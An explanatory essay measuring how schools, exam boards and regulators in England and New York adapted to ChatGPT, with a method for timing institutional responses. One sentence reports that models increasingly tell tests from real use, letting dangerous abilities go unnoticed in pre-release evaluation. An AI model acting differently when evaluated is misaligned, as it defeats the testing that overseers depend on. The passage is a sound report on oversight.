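# How fast institutions adapted after ChatGPT, and what that predicts for future capability jumps

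## What ChatGPT changed for schools, universities and exams

ChatGPT is a chatbot that replies to typed questions and instructions using a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Almost anyone with an internet connection could then get a passable essay, summary or piece of computer code in seconds, for free. Much of what schools, universities and exam boards grade is written work of this kind, so they had to decide whether to forbid the tool, permit it or change how they assess people. The quickest decided within weeks, while many American universities still had no clear position in the spring of 2024. Because the release and most of the decisions can be dated, the episode is a rare chance to measure how long public bodies take to respond when AI suddenly becomes able to do something they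 had built their rules around.

### The release

OpenAI launched ChatGPT with little ceremony, describing it as a free research preview meant to gather feedback (OpenAI, 2022). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "an early demo of what's possible" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had taken a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, and tuned it for conversation. People wrote sample dialogues for the model to imitate, others ranked alternative replies by quality, and further training made the model favour the kinds of replies that ranked well.

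ChatGPT could explain, summarise, debug code and write almost any short text on request. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, judged its output often smooth enough for a high school class or even a college course, though rarely as polished as an expert's. It also had defects, but most would not have stopped a student from using it for an essay. OpenAI warned that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, that slightly rewording a question could turn "I don't know" into a correct answer, and that it guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking. Kahn added that it could not cite its sources and had almost no information about events after 2021.

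In December 2022, physicists at Durham University tested how AI-written essays would be marked in a module on the history, philosophy and ethics of physics. For *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution*, Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues (2022) used five essay questions, including one on whether Kuhn or Popper describes physics better. They worked mainly with davinci-003, a model closely related to ChatGPT that OpenAI had released around the same time. The model wrote fifty answers of about 300 words each, which the team assembled unedited into ten scripts and gave to five markers. The scripts averaged 71 out of 100, the same as students on the module typically average and just inside the range for a First, the top class of British degree.

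The comparison is rough, although the numbers match. The team compared the model's marks with the module's usual average because it had no student answers to the same exam, and 300-word answers were relatively easy for a model of that generation. Getting fifty distinct answers also took some knowledge, though a student would need only one. When asked for the most important advance in natural philosophy between 1100 and 1400, the model usually gave the scientific method, so the researchers varied the answers by naming Bacon or Buridan in the prompt.

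Nobody in education panicked in 2020, when OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3, the older model from which these tools descend. This was mostly because access came through an API, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model. The technology was hardly secret, since OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) counted more than 300 applications nine months after the API opened. But developers had to join a waitlist until November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021), and few of the resulting products caught on. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalled that copywriting was the one trade in which people built real businesses on GPT-3. He also noticed that developers kept chatting with the model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing it.

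ChatGPT's chat window was new, but the models had also improved, particularly at doing what a user asked. The Durham result came largely from a model in the Playground, however, so the ability to write a first-class short essay did not depend on ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT let people use such a model without knowing what an API was. Kahn reports that students were using ChatGPT for homework within 24 hours and that more than a million people had tried it within five days.

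ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI too. Altman told an audience in January 2023 that he would have expected roughly a tenth of the attention, so it is hard to blame exam boards for having no policy ready. But OpenAI, unlike the exam boards, knew that a much stronger model already existed. By Altman's recollection, GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, and staff who had grown used to it no longer thought GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was very good. Schools and universities spent the winter working out how to respond to the weaker model.

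### Why education was hit early

Unsupervised assessment is graded work that students do without anyone watching, such as essays, coursework and take-home exams. The Durham module is typical in giving students 48 hours to answer five questions wherever they like. School qualifications use unsupervised assessment too. In England the official term is non-exam assessment, which covers coursework and similar tasks that count towards a grade. International Baccalaureate diploma candidates write an extended essay of up to 4,000 words over several months.

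Institutions knew that some students cheated on this work, but they relied on cheating being expensive, risky or both. Paying someone else to write an essay, known as contract cheating, cost money and meant dealing with a stranger. Copying from published sources was free, but software could catch it by matching the text to the original. ChatGPT weakened both protections. *Waiting, Banning, and Embracing* (Xiao, Chen and Bao, 2023) observes that it sharply lowered the cost of contract cheating. Its text is also newly generated, so there is no original to match. When the Durham team ran its ten scripts through two plagiarism checkers, the average scores were 7% and 2%, and the software highlighted only the exam questions.

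Yeadon and colleagues found that, on their numbers, students in the bottom third of the class would gain by handing in AI-written work instead of their own. They also pointed out that a university cannot reasonably accuse anyone without conclusive proof. A later study of the same module, *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (2024), compared human and AI essays. It left the 2022/23 coursework out of the human sample because the researchers could no longer be sure who had written it, though the university still had to give those students a mark.

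Few other institutions were as exposed to ChatGPT on the day of its release as schools and universities, because students could use it without the institution's permission. A hospital or a bank that wants new software has to buy it, check it and train its staff, which delays adoption and gives managers time to think. Students needed only an account, and they could use ChatGPT at home on their own devices before the people who write assessment rules had tried it. The release also came in the middle of an academic year, when courses were already designed and enrolled students were working under the old rules.

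Secure assessment, which means assessment under conditions that show the student did the work, such as a supervised exam or an oral, was an obvious remedy from the start. In December 2022, Yeadon and colleagues suggested that the solution might be as simple as having students write the same essays under invigilation. That is probably right for a 300-word answer, but a project that takes months can't be done in an exam hall. Supervision also needs rooms, staff, timetables and someone with the authority to order the change.

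### Who can decide what

In English schools that authority is split. Exam boards such as AQA and Pearson write the syllabuses, set and mark the papers, and award the grades. They publish common rules on malpractice through a shared body, the Joint Council for Qualifications, so they can tell teachers how to supervise coursework and can disqualify a candidate who submits a chatbot's work. But they cannot abolish the coursework in a national qualification on their own, because the exam regulator, Ofqual, fixes how much of each subject's grade may come from it, and the government's education department decides what the subject must contain. The International Baccalaureate, which runs its own diploma across many countries, has more freedom.

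Universities in Britain, the United States and Australia award their own degrees and write their own rules on misconduct, but in practice much of the power lies with course instructors. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2023; revised to cover policies up to April 2024) looked at 104 leading American universities and found that none had banned the tools outright. Ten allowed them on conditions such as proper citation, 57 left the decision to instructors, and 37 were undecided or had announced no clear stance. Of the 57, 27 treated AI use as forbidden unless the instructor allowed it. Xiao and colleagues found that 43 of the world's top 500 universities had some form of ban in May 2023, but 29 of those let individual instructors depart from it. A university's response may therefore consist of one dated policy and several hundred decisions by lecturers that have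 no recorded date, which makes it harder to tell when universities adapted than when exam boards did.

Higher education regulators, such as the Office for Students in England and the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency in Australia, decide which institutions may operate and on what conditions. They can demand evidence that a degree reflects the student's own ability, but they do not set essay questions.

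Roughly 13,000 local school districts run America's public schools. A district can block a website on its own network within hours, but the block does not affect a student's phone at home. A district can also write an honesty code, buy software and train teachers. The states set academic standards, run annual tests and issue guidance to districts, and a state legislature can require districts to adopt a policy. Federal law bars the national government from dictating what schools teach.

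Elsewhere a single ministry may hold most of these powers. In France or Singapore, the national ministry sets the curriculum and controls the main exams, directly or through an agency, so one decision can bind every state school. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, can only advise ministries worldwide.

A teacher or a district's IT department can act the same day, but only on a small part of the problem. The bodies that control national qualifications can change much more, but they can't fairly do so overnight because their decisions affect hundreds of thousands of candidates, many of them halfway through a course.

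### From chatbots to stronger systems

A capability jump is a release after which AI can do, easily and at little or no cost, tasks that an institution's rules assumed only people could do. The definition depends on each institution's rules rather than on a benchmark score, so one release can be a jump for some institutions and not others. ChatGPT was a capability jump for a history department that grades by essay, but not for a driving examiner. The definition includes ease and price because essay-writing services had sold coursework for years and GPT-3 could produce fluent paragraphs in 2020, but neither was free and easy enough to undermine the rules for everyone at once.

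Reaction time is the number of days from a chosen start date, normally 30 November 2022 (day 0), to a defined response. For example, Xiao and colleagues record that the University of Cambridge revised its misconduct policy in April 2023 to cover AI-generated content, a reaction time of 122 to 151 days. The number means little unless the type of response is specified, because institutions can issue a statement or block a website long before they publish guidance, set binding rules, train staff or redesign an exam.

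These numbers matter in late 2026 because AI systems have changed far more than the institutions have. In November, the evaluation group METR reported that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But when Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

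Governments, regulators and independent evaluators now have to check and limit what AI developers build and release. Like an exam board in December 2022, they must decide whether to act before the evidence is firm, but with more at stake. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The time education took to respond to a chatbot may help predict how quickly these bodies will respond to much stronger systems.

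AI overseers could adapt faster or slower than education did. They are specialists, and some exist only to oversee AI, whereas an exam board in 2022 had many other duties. But education's problem was easy to diagnose, because any examiner could paste last year's question into ChatGPT and read the result within a minute. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the public already has it.

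## How to time an institution's response

Timing an institution's response requires a start date and an end date, and people can reasonably disagree about both. The end date is harder to choose because it depends on what counts as a response. But the choice of start date alone can change the measured response time by years.

### Choosing the start date

On 11 June 2020, 902 days before ChatGPT, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers who requested access (OpenAI, 2020). It dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, 377 days before ChatGPT, and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after. A researcher could time an institution's response from any of these dates, or from the day the institution first learned that it had a problem.

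Two responses by New York City's public schools, the largest school system in the United States, show how much the choice matters. Officials confirmed on 3 January 2023 that they had blocked ChatGPT, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. The school system released its first guidance on AI on 24 March 2026 (New York City Public Schools, 2026).

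| Start date | Days to the confirmed block | Days to the first guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 opens on request, 11 June 2020 | 936 | 2,112 |
| GPT-3 waiting list ends, 18 November 2021 | 411 | 1,587 |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 34 | 1,210 |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | −70 | 1,106 |

The block came 34 days after ChatGPT's release, ten weeks before GPT-4's, and more than two and a half years after an earlier starting point. The guidance was slow from any of these starting points. Counting from GPT-4 instead of ChatGPT shortens the wait for it by only 9%, so the choice of starting point matters much more for quick responses than for slow ones.

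Counting from GPT-3's release measures how far ahead an institution looks. That is fair for a body whose whole job is to watch AI, but harsh for a school district, since few students could have used the model. Counting from GPT-4's release makes sense for an assessment that the first version of ChatGPT failed and GPT-4 passed, but for short essays it leaves out fifteen weeks in which students were already using ChatGPT. The best default is 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT's release brought the capability jump to most of education.

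Measuring from the day an institution first learned of the problem rewards institutions for not looking for it. A university that ignores chatbots for nine months and acts the morning after its first scandal would have a response time of one day. The date is also usually missing from the record. *New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT*, an article in the trade magazine Government Technology, reports that a spokeswoman said the department had blocked ChatGPT in December after schools asked it to. Outsiders can tell only that the department knew at some point in December and acted within about a month of knowing.

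In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about robots, Liu (2026) makes better use of this date by separating the time a technology's effects take to become reliably visible from the time institutions then take to begin a substantive response. This split is worth making where the dates exist, because better monitoring reveals effects sooner but does little to speed up a slow committee. The total delay is still measured from the capability jump, so an institution can't appear faster by ignoring the effects. With ChatGPT, the effects were visible almost at once, and nearly all of the delay came afterwards.

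### Five stages and a test for each

Researchers have to state which stage each reaction time measures, because "it responded in 34 days" could describe a spokesperson's remark or a rebuilt examination. Each stage also needs a test that two coders (people who read the same records separately and assign the dates) would apply the same way. The test has to rest on a document or event that both coders can point to, rather than on a judgment such as whether the institution took the matter seriously.

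| Stage | Test | Date to record | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement or block | An official speaks publicly for the institution about generative AI, or the institution cuts off access on its own systems | Whichever comes first | A teacher's own opinion |
| 2. Written guidance | The institution issues a document telling staff or students how to handle AI in at least one named task | First day they could read it | A promise of guidance, a new task force |
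| 3. Binding rule | A text sets out what someone must or may not do with AI, and the institution can act on a breach | Day it takes effect | Advice worded as "should" |
| 4. Delivery | Staff across the institution can take AI training or use an approved AI tool | First day it is open to all of them | A pilot, a purchase announcement |
| 5. Redesign | Students take an assessment whose format the institution changed because of AI | Day the first students take it | A plan, a consultation |

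Liu uses a single threshold instead. The lag ends when an institution changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. This threshold is sensible for anyone who wants only one number, and most of what institutions did in early 2023 would not meet it. But it doesn't measure the time between an institution's first announcement and its first rule, which in New York was far longer than the time to the first announcement.

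Coders also have to agree in advance whose behaviour they are coding. A rule that stops teachers from grading with AI is binding, but it doesn't apply to a student who hands in a chatbot's essay. Coders should record an end date as well as a start date for every response, since institutions sometimes reverse their decisions.

### New York City, 2022 to 2026

| Day | Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
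| 1–31 | December 2022 | Department blocks ChatGPT; officials confirm it on day 34 | 1 |
| 169 | 18 May 2023 | Chancellor gives up the block | 1 withdrawn |
| 308 | 4 October 2023 | Department announces an AI Policy Lab | No new stage |
| 1,210 | 24 March 2026 | Department publishes its first guidance | 2 |
| 1,372 | 2 September 2026 | City announces a one-year moratorium for younger pupils | 3, from the start of term on day 1,380 |

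The block was quick because it covered only the department's own devices and networks, and a school that wanted to study the technology could ask for access. The usual figure of 34 days measures the time until the department confirmed the block to the press. For the block itself, a careful coder would enter a range of 1 to 31 days.

In May the school system's chancellor reversed course. In *ChatGPT Caught NYC Schools Off Guard*, Banks (2023) wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had obscured what the technology could offer, but maintained that the initial caution had been justified. He also noted that the city had never banned ChatGPT entirely, but had put it on the same restricted list as YouTube and Netflix. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023) reported the same day that the city had lifted the ban. A table of first responses would list New York among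 the quick ones, at 34 days, even though the city abandoned the measure 135 days later.

After that the city had no systemwide guidance on AI for 1,041 days, though it made several announcements. *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) reported that the AI Policy Lab would study privacy, communication with parents and whether students should use tools like ChatGPT for assignments, and would be the hub for similar labs in roughly 15 districts. Under Liu's threshold this might count as a formal review, but on the five-stage scale it was a plan to write guidance, which does not count. A year later, on day 688, teachers were still waiting. *Some NYC teachers experiment with AI-powered tools* (Chalkbeat, 2024) quoted the department as saying that it was "currently developing guidelines", and the guidelines appeared 522 days later.

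The March 2026 guidance sorted uses of AI into green, yellow and red. Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools* lists brainstorming lesson plans as a green use and translation for bilingual learners as a yellow one, which a trained professional had to check. Grading, discipline and counselling were red. The department said its staff and advisers had developed the document over the previous year, so drafting accounts for less than a third of the 1,210 days. Some schools had stopped waiting and written their own policies.

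Two coders could easily disagree about this document. Noel Hidalgo of the civic technology group BetaNYC wrote that the March guidelines "restricted nothing" (Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*), yet the department's announcement included a list of prohibited uses. Both descriptions make some sense because the prohibitions applied to staff, not students. Almost all student use fell under the yellow light, which left the decision to individual teachers, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. A coder asking about students would therefore record written guidance in March 2026, while one asking about grading by teachers could arguably record a binding rule.

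The department had planned to publish a final version in June. Parents wanted something much stricter, and by late May the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, was conceding "We missed the mark", according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026). Chalkbeat counted nearly 6,500 comments on the draft when officials postponed the final text. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) reports that in July Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the final text was ready.

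On 2 September the city announced a one-year ban on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade (age 13 or 14). The ban affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the school system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High schools may run five supervised pilots with at most 50,000 students in total. The rule is binding, but the city hurried it out after a long wait. The written policy went online that evening, eight days before term, and Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) noted that officials had not yet named the 38 software products whose AI features they were disabling. At the press conference, Mayor Zohran Mamdani left enforcement to principals, superintendents and teachers (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

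Delivery had barely begun. The policy requires every high school student to take two 45-minute lessons on AI during the year, but the test for delivery concerns staff, and pilots do not count. The software vetting process that the department created in 2023 does not count either, because it applies to every outside vendor and is not specific to AI. On redesign, the policy does not change how schools assess students. When a reporter asked about students using AI to cheat at home, Samuels said the department would keep supporting teachers. Fear of cheating had helped prompt the block, but almost four years later the city had mostly regulated AI use inside schools.

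The moratorium may not last either. It expires after a year unless the city renews it, and an advisory coalition is due to make recommendations in April 2027.

### Institutions that have not responded yet

New York had not redesigned assessment when last checked, so we know only that its reaction time is more than 1,372 days. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Excluding these cases makes institutions look faster than they are, because slow institutions are the most likely not to have responded yet.

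In an invented example, six of ten institutions issued written guidance, on days 30, 60, 100, 180, 300 and 420. The other four had published nothing when last checked, on days 120, 250, 600 and 600. The average of the six responders is 182 days and their median, the midpoint of the ordered values, is 140. Both figures are too low for the whole group. Even if the other four had published on the day of their last check, the average of all ten would be 266 days, and the true average is higher because they had not.

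A survival curve makes use of all ten. It shows the share of institutions still without guidance on each day, and the usual way to calculate it is the Kaplan–Meier method. On every day when someone publishes, the researcher divides the number publishing (*d*) by the number still under observation and without guidance just before (*n*), subtracts the result from one, and multiplies the running share by what is left:

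*S(t)* = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all publication days up to *t*

| Day | Still waiting and observed (*n*) | Publish (*d*) | 1 − *d*/*n* | Share without guidance, *S(t)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 60 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 100 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 180 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 300 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 44% |
| 420 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 29% |

The number of institutions still waiting falls from seven to six between days 100 and 180, although none publishes in that time. The researcher last checked one of them on day 120, so it counts as waiting until then and drops out of the calculation afterwards. Another drops out for the same reason on day 250. The median reaction time is the first day on which the curve reaches 50% or less. Here that is day 300, more than twice the median for the responders alone.

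The median is a better summary than an ordinary average because it can be calculated once half the group has responded. An average requires every institution's response time, and some institutions may never act. If the curve has not yet fallen to 50%, we can report the median only as "more than" the last day observed.

The average response time also depends on when the researcher stops counting. For the same institutions, a researcher who stopped on day 150 would have found three that had responded, in an average of 63 days, and one who stopped on day 600 would have found six, with an average of 182 days. A survey in the first spring after a release will nearly always make institutions look faster than they are, because it leaves out those that have yet to respond.

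The method assumes that institutions that drop out early resemble those that stay. If the one last seen on day 120 stopped answering emails because it had nothing to report, the true curve is higher. Ten cases are also very few, and the last two steps in the table are based on four and three institutions, respectively.

Real data are usually messier. Wang and colleagues found 37 leading American universities undecided or silent in spring 2024, so those universities are right-censored at roughly day 500. Xiao and colleagues' count of policies at 500 universities comes from a single month, so without further research it shows which universities had acted by then, but seldom when they acted.

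### Mistakes in the counting

Press statements are the easiest evidence to find and to overrate, so coders need to read the policy itself. In March 2026, New York announced guidance that "includes policies on academic integrity". Remapping Debate's *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026) pointed out that the document itself listed "homework and academic integrity" among the topics still under development. Politicians can also understate what has been issued. Mamdani told reporters in September that the schools had been operating "in the absence of central guidance", which would imply that the March document did not exist.

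Survey questions can also blur the difference between having a policy and considering one. Klein reports that in autumn 2023 Keith Krueger, who runs an association of school technology officials, asked a group of Californian superintendents and technology officials whether they had AI policies. Few raised their hands, but nearly all did when he asked whether they were considering one.

A sample of famous institutions is biased because speed is part of what made them newsworthy. Banks counted more than 1,000 news articles about New York's response between January and May 2023. Several other large districts did not immediately reply when Chalkbeat asked what they were doing, and a district that does nothing rarely makes the news. Researchers can avoid this bias by drawing names at random from a complete list before looking anything up, and keeping the ones for which nothing turns up. New York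 can illustrate the method, but it would be a poor guide to the typical district.

Web pages change after publication, often without notice. New York City Public Schools' current policy, on a page headed *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, has no issue date. The department's March 2026 announcement now has a banner linking to the September policy, and OpenAI later added a note to its ChatGPT launch post. The first archived copy that contains a rule gives the latest day the institution could have published it, and the last copy without the rule usually gives the earliest. If the two dates are months apart, coders should record the range instead of picking a date.

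An institution's reaction time doesn't show whether its response was good. Mamdani in effect praised Samuels for not having "confused speed with progress", and the block of 2022 supports his point. But a slow response isn't necessarily better. New York took 1,210 days to produce its first guidance, and the chancellor disowned it about two months later.

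## How long exam boards and exam regulators took

England's exam boards published joint guidance on AI 118 days after ChatGPT's release, almost three years before New York City's schools had any. Changing the coursework has taken much longer. On 30 November 2026, four years after the release, unsupervised essays still counted towards some A levels, which many English students take at 18. The regulator had promised only twelve days earlier to propose an alternative.

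### When the first guidance came out

The exam boards' guidance on AI was available by 28 March 2023, earlier than the publication date given by their shared body, the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ). That day, the board Cambridge OCR told teachers in *JCQ guidance AI use in assessments now available* that they could already download it from JCQ's website. The education magazine Tes covered it the same day in *Coursework should be completed under ‘direct supervision’ amid AI fears* (2023), and another board, AQA, followed a day later with *Artificial intelligence use in assessments* (2023). JCQ describes the guidance as first published in April 2023, and the revised edition of its *AI Use in Assessments* (2023) is dated 26 April 2023, day 147.

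The right date is therefore 28 March 2023, day 118. The original edition had no date on its cover, so JCQ may have reissued it in April, or somebody may have got the date wrong when preparing the revision. Either way, the reaction time ends on the first day staff could read the original edition. A coder who used the date on the revision's cover would overstate the reaction time by 29 days, or about a quarter.

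### An old rule applied to a new tool

JCQ could move quickly because its regulations already required students to submit only their own work. Its *AI Use in Assessments* (2023) told teachers that most ways of preventing AI misuse were not new, and explained how the existing rules applied to chatbots.

Students could use AI only where an assessment allowed internet access, and they had to show that the finished work was their own. They had to name the tool, give the date, keep an uneditable copy of their questions and the tool's answers, and explain how they had used the tool. Even acknowledged AI text would earn no marks, because it did not show what the student could do. A student who passed it off as original work could be disqualified or banned from taking qualifications for several years.

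Teachers had to investigate work they doubted was the student's own, and accepting it without investigating could count as malpractice. JCQ suggested having students do enough of the work in class for the teacher to vouch for the rest, checking drafts, and talking to students about what they had written. Its warning signs included American spelling, invented references and a typed essay from someone who normally wrote by hand.

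This was written guidance, stage 2 on the five-stage scale. For students it was also a binding rule, stage 3, because it set out what they must do with AI and the boards could punish a breach. Stage 3 requires a text about AI. Without that requirement, the boards' reaction time would be zero, because a student who handed in a chatbot's essay on 1 December 2022 was already cheating. The requirement is sensible here because, before March 2023, students had no way of knowing whether the boards allowed them to ask a chatbot for ideas or quote it with a reference.

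Schools had a general duty to make sure their procedures could cope with AI misuse. But JCQ worded many of the specific steps, including updating malpractice policies, as things schools "should" do, so those steps count as advice under the test.

The guidance also left the coursework unchanged. It called for supervision only "where appropriate", so a student could still do much of an essay at home. Booth notes in *ChatGPT* that the head of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had made a similar suggestion about supervised work earlier that month. Ofqual had therefore reached stage 1, a public statement, by March 2023.

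### Two revisions in two years

JCQ published the first revision of its guidance on 2 February 2024, day 429. According to AQA's *Updated JCQ guidance* (2024), the revision followed a survey and added real malpractice cases and advice on authenticating the work of private candidates, who enter exams without being students at the school. The cases are useful to teachers deciding whether to report a suspicious essay, but adding them did not move the boards to a new stage.

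JCQ published the second revision, *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), on 30 April 2025, day 882. It now addressed head teachers as well as classroom staff, and the specific steps for schools had become mandatory, worded as "must". JCQ's general regulations required every school to have a malpractice policy covering AI, available for inspection. Schools also needed a procedure for dealing with suspected misuse before a student signed the declaration that the work was their own. If teachers used AI to help with marking, a person still had to review all the work and decide the mark.

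So schools had a binding rule by day 882. It may have taken effect earlier, because the requirement comes from a separate rulebook that the revision quotes. Much of the rest of the revision was similar to the earlier version. It called AI misuse "relatively new" instead of "new", and JCQ's example reference still cited ChatGPT 3.5, with the year changed from 2023 to 2025.

By then JCQ also offered a poster for students, an information sheet for teachers and two slide presentations, one of them for senior leaders to use with their staff. The table below marks these materials as arguable evidence of delivery, stage 4. Every school could use the slides to train its teachers, but publishing them doesn't show that any training took place, as attendance at a course would.

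### Ofqual's letters

Ofqual, the exam regulator, left most of this work to the boards until 2 March 2026, 1,188 days after ChatGPT's release. That day its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, wrote to the boards' chief executives asking for immediate steps to make students more aware of what counted as misuse, and to deter, detect and prevent it better (Ofqual, 2026). These steps had to include stricter checks in which students and teachers confirm whose work it is. The boards had until the end of the month to explain what they would do.

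The letter put pressure on the boards but gave students and teachers no new instructions, so it did not reach a new stage. The public could not easily judge the results. Booth reported in April, in *Scrapping essays over AI fears ‘never off the table’, says Ofqual boss*, that Bauckham had found some of the boards' proposals interesting and that all four boards had refused to release their replies.

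School leaders got their own instructions a week after the letter, on day 1,195. Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) asks them to find out which of their qualifications include coursework, brief staff on the JCQ rules, check that school policies cover AI and warn students of the consequences. It says teachers who doubt a student's work should ask the student to explain it, then follow the school's malpractice procedure if they are still not satisfied. The pack meets the test for written guidance. Most of it repeats what JCQ told schools in March 2023, which suggests either that many schools had not done it or that Ofqual could not tell whether they had.

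The boards received fuller advice on 27 April, day 1,244. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) creates no new requirements. It helps boards find the weak points in their assessments, as part of their existing duty to take "all reasonable steps" against malpractice. An extended essay written over several weeks is easier to fake than a live performance, and students have more reason to cheat on a task that counts for much of the grade. A task about one particular data set may be harder for AI to answer, though Ofqual cautions that more specific tasks can invite other forms of cheating.

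The note describes drawbacks to some remedies. If a board cuts off internet access, students can no longer show the full range of research skills that the coursework was supposed to test. If moderators spend their time looking for AI use, they have less time to check schools' marking. If no proportionate remedy works, a board may have to remove or replace the assessment, as far as the regulations allow.

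### New forms and a promised redesign

One change that fits the demand in Ofqual's March letter took effect on 1 September 2026 (day 1,371), 183 days after the letter. Pearson's *Updated non-examination assessment authentication sheets for all English qualifications* (2026) reports that all the boards had rewritten the AI section of the forms on which students and teachers confirm that work is genuine. The change is binding, and Pearson treats failure to use the new form as malpractice.

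The change is also modest. The old form already contained an AI declaration, and Pearson still accepted the old form for the November 2026 exams. In practice, schools must use the new form from the summer 2027 submissions, although they may attach it to an old one. Pearson announced the change a week before it took effect and was still replacing the forms in its syllabuses at the time.

Vocational students sign a similar declaration. City & Guilds' *NEA Candidate and Assessor Declaration of Authenticity* (2026), a JCQ form dated July, warns that breaking the rules can lead to zero marks or disqualification from every exam. Signing it makes it harder for students to claim they didn't know the rules, but it doesn't help teachers tell who wrote an essay.

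Over the year, Bauckham moved from policing coursework towards changing it. In April he told Booth that scrapping coursework could never be ruled out and might sometimes be right. He also mentioned milder options, such as having teachers sign off work in progress at more stages, or setting stricter requirements for sources and footnotes. In July he promised "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in reformed qualifications (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

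The commitment came on 18 November, day 1,449. In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), Bauckham wrote that it was increasingly difficult to establish whether unsupervised work, especially extended writing, was entirely the student's own. Ofqual would "soon" propose changes to coursework in A level history and the three English A levels, and would consider other subjects. He invited the boards to send ideas before any formal consultation. (The letter also covers wearable technology in exam halls.)

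In *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), an article published the same day, Bauckham wrote that under the existing approach, teachers have to look for unfamiliar writing styles, sudden improvements and essays much longer than expected, and then decide when a suspicion is strong enough to report. JCQ had given teachers much the same job in 2023.

The November letter is still only a plan, so it does not count as redesign (stage 5). The consultation that Ofqual opened on 30 November does not count either, because it concerns GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, and follows a wider curriculum reform whose first courses start in September 2029. England's reaction time for redesigning A level coursework is therefore known only to exceed 1,461 days (right-censored).

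The delay has put less at risk than it would have in a system with more coursework. Booth reports that earlier Conservative reforms had removed most coursework, leaving extended writing worth 20% of the grade in A level history and English. Those reforms were made for other reasons, but they meant that most exams in England were already supervised before ChatGPT existed, which gave the boards much of the protection they needed. Still, 20% is easily enough to change a student's grade, and it is hard to see why those essays would have been less vulnerable in 2023 than in 2026.

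### What the malpractice figures leave out

Official figures show little sign of a crisis. Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) records 100 cases of plagiarism involving AI in England's summer 2025 exams, up from 85 a year earlier. That was 2% of the 5,025 proven cases of student malpractice. Phones and other communication devices accounted for 2,225. Nearly 1.4 million students received results, though many would have had little or no written coursework to cheat on.

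These figures count only students against whom the board proved a case and imposed a penalty. Bauckham wrote in his March letter that detected cases remained relatively low, but that teachers and others were seriously concerned about the real extent of misuse. The figures can't show whether few students cheat with AI or few of those who do are caught.

The official total leaves out some cases because of JCQ's procedure. If a teacher suspects AI use before the student has signed the declaration, the school must deal with it internally and does not need to tell the exam board. This is reasonable, since a warning and a rewrite may be all that a 17-year-old needs. But a teacher who reads drafts early can therefore lower the official total even if just as many students try to misuse AI.

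The trend since 2022 is also odd. Applying Ofqual's percentages to its totals gives about 86 cases of plagiarism alone in summer 2022, before ChatGPT, and about 88 in summer 2023. Students took up ChatGPT within a day, so it probably led to more additional plagiarism by the following summer than these figures show. More likely, teachers and examiners had not yet learned to recognise it, or could not prove it when they did. The figure then rose to about 155 in 2024 and fell to about 126 in 2025, even as cases involving AI increased.

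*Cheating now worst in functional skills exams* (Camden, 2026) reports that 320 of 420 plagiarism cases in one large group of vocational qualifications in 2024–25 involved AI, more than three times the GCSE and A level total. Plagiarism had risen from 4.8% to 34.3% of student malpractice in that group in two years. More coursework may explain some of the difference, but Ofqual has no data on the reasons and says a rise in reports may reflect better detection.

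Readers could also misunderstand the penalties quoted in the March letter and again in the briefing pack for schools. In 2025, students lost a whole GCSE or A level in 1,125 cases and lost marks in nearly 2,000. Both totals cover every kind of malpractice, including phones in exam halls, but they appear beside a warning about AI coursework. This makes punishment for AI coursework look far more common than it could have been with 100 such cases.

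### Exam boards elsewhere

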